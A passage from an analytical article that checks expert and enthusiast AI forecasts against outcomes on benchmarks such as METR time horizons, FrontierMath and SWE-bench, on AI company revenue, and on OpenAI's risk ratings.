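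The panel's time-horizon forecasts look more doubtful. In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That was close to the average rate since 2019, but recent progress had been nearly twice as fast. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 18 minutes short of the median forecast for the end of the year.

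If the horizon doubled every four months from that point, it would reach eight hours by about October 2026. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. Such a result may be hard to confirm because METR has too few long tasks.

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% by the end of that year. The experts' forecast of 75% by the end of 2030 now looks much too low. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected version of Tier 4, which is harder than the tiers in the panel's question. The official result could still be lower, because the panel's rules call for the original problems if Epoch changes them.

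The Millennium Prize question is still open. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by the end of 2027, and 20% by the end of 2030. For a yes, the Clay Mathematics Institute must report a solution, and a majority of five specialists must then agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. If the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets these conditions by the end of 2027, the 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81.

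Some experts gave low probabilities because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Their estimates may reflect this delay more than an expectation of slow AI progress.

All these questions depend on how quickly language models improve, so the errors on them aren't independent. But they follow the same pattern as the 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters also expected too little progress. This is a reason to think the panel's date for AGI may be too late, though it doesn't show by how much. A panellist could have misjudged FrontierMath badly and still be right that some occupations will take decades to automate.

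### A year of forecasts by AI enthusiasts

The people in AI Digest's survey did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
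| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, so these enthusiasts did not consistently overestimate progress. The SWE-bench result puzzled Epoch AI, which doubted that faulty questions could have kept scores near 80%. But The Decoder later reported that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty tests affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, and may explain much of the shortfall.

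The forecasters did less well on risk. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three areas. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Some people had expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report such results, and many had underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert.

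The biggest surprise was revenue. Many respondents expected the three companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, even when measured from a corrected starting point of $6.4 billion instead of the outdated $4.7 billion given in the survey. The respondents were among the people most optimistic about AI, but they still underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half.

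Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The second group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. An early AGI date is therefore little reason to distrust a leader's forecast for next year, and an accurate forecast for next year is only weak evidence that their AGI date is right.
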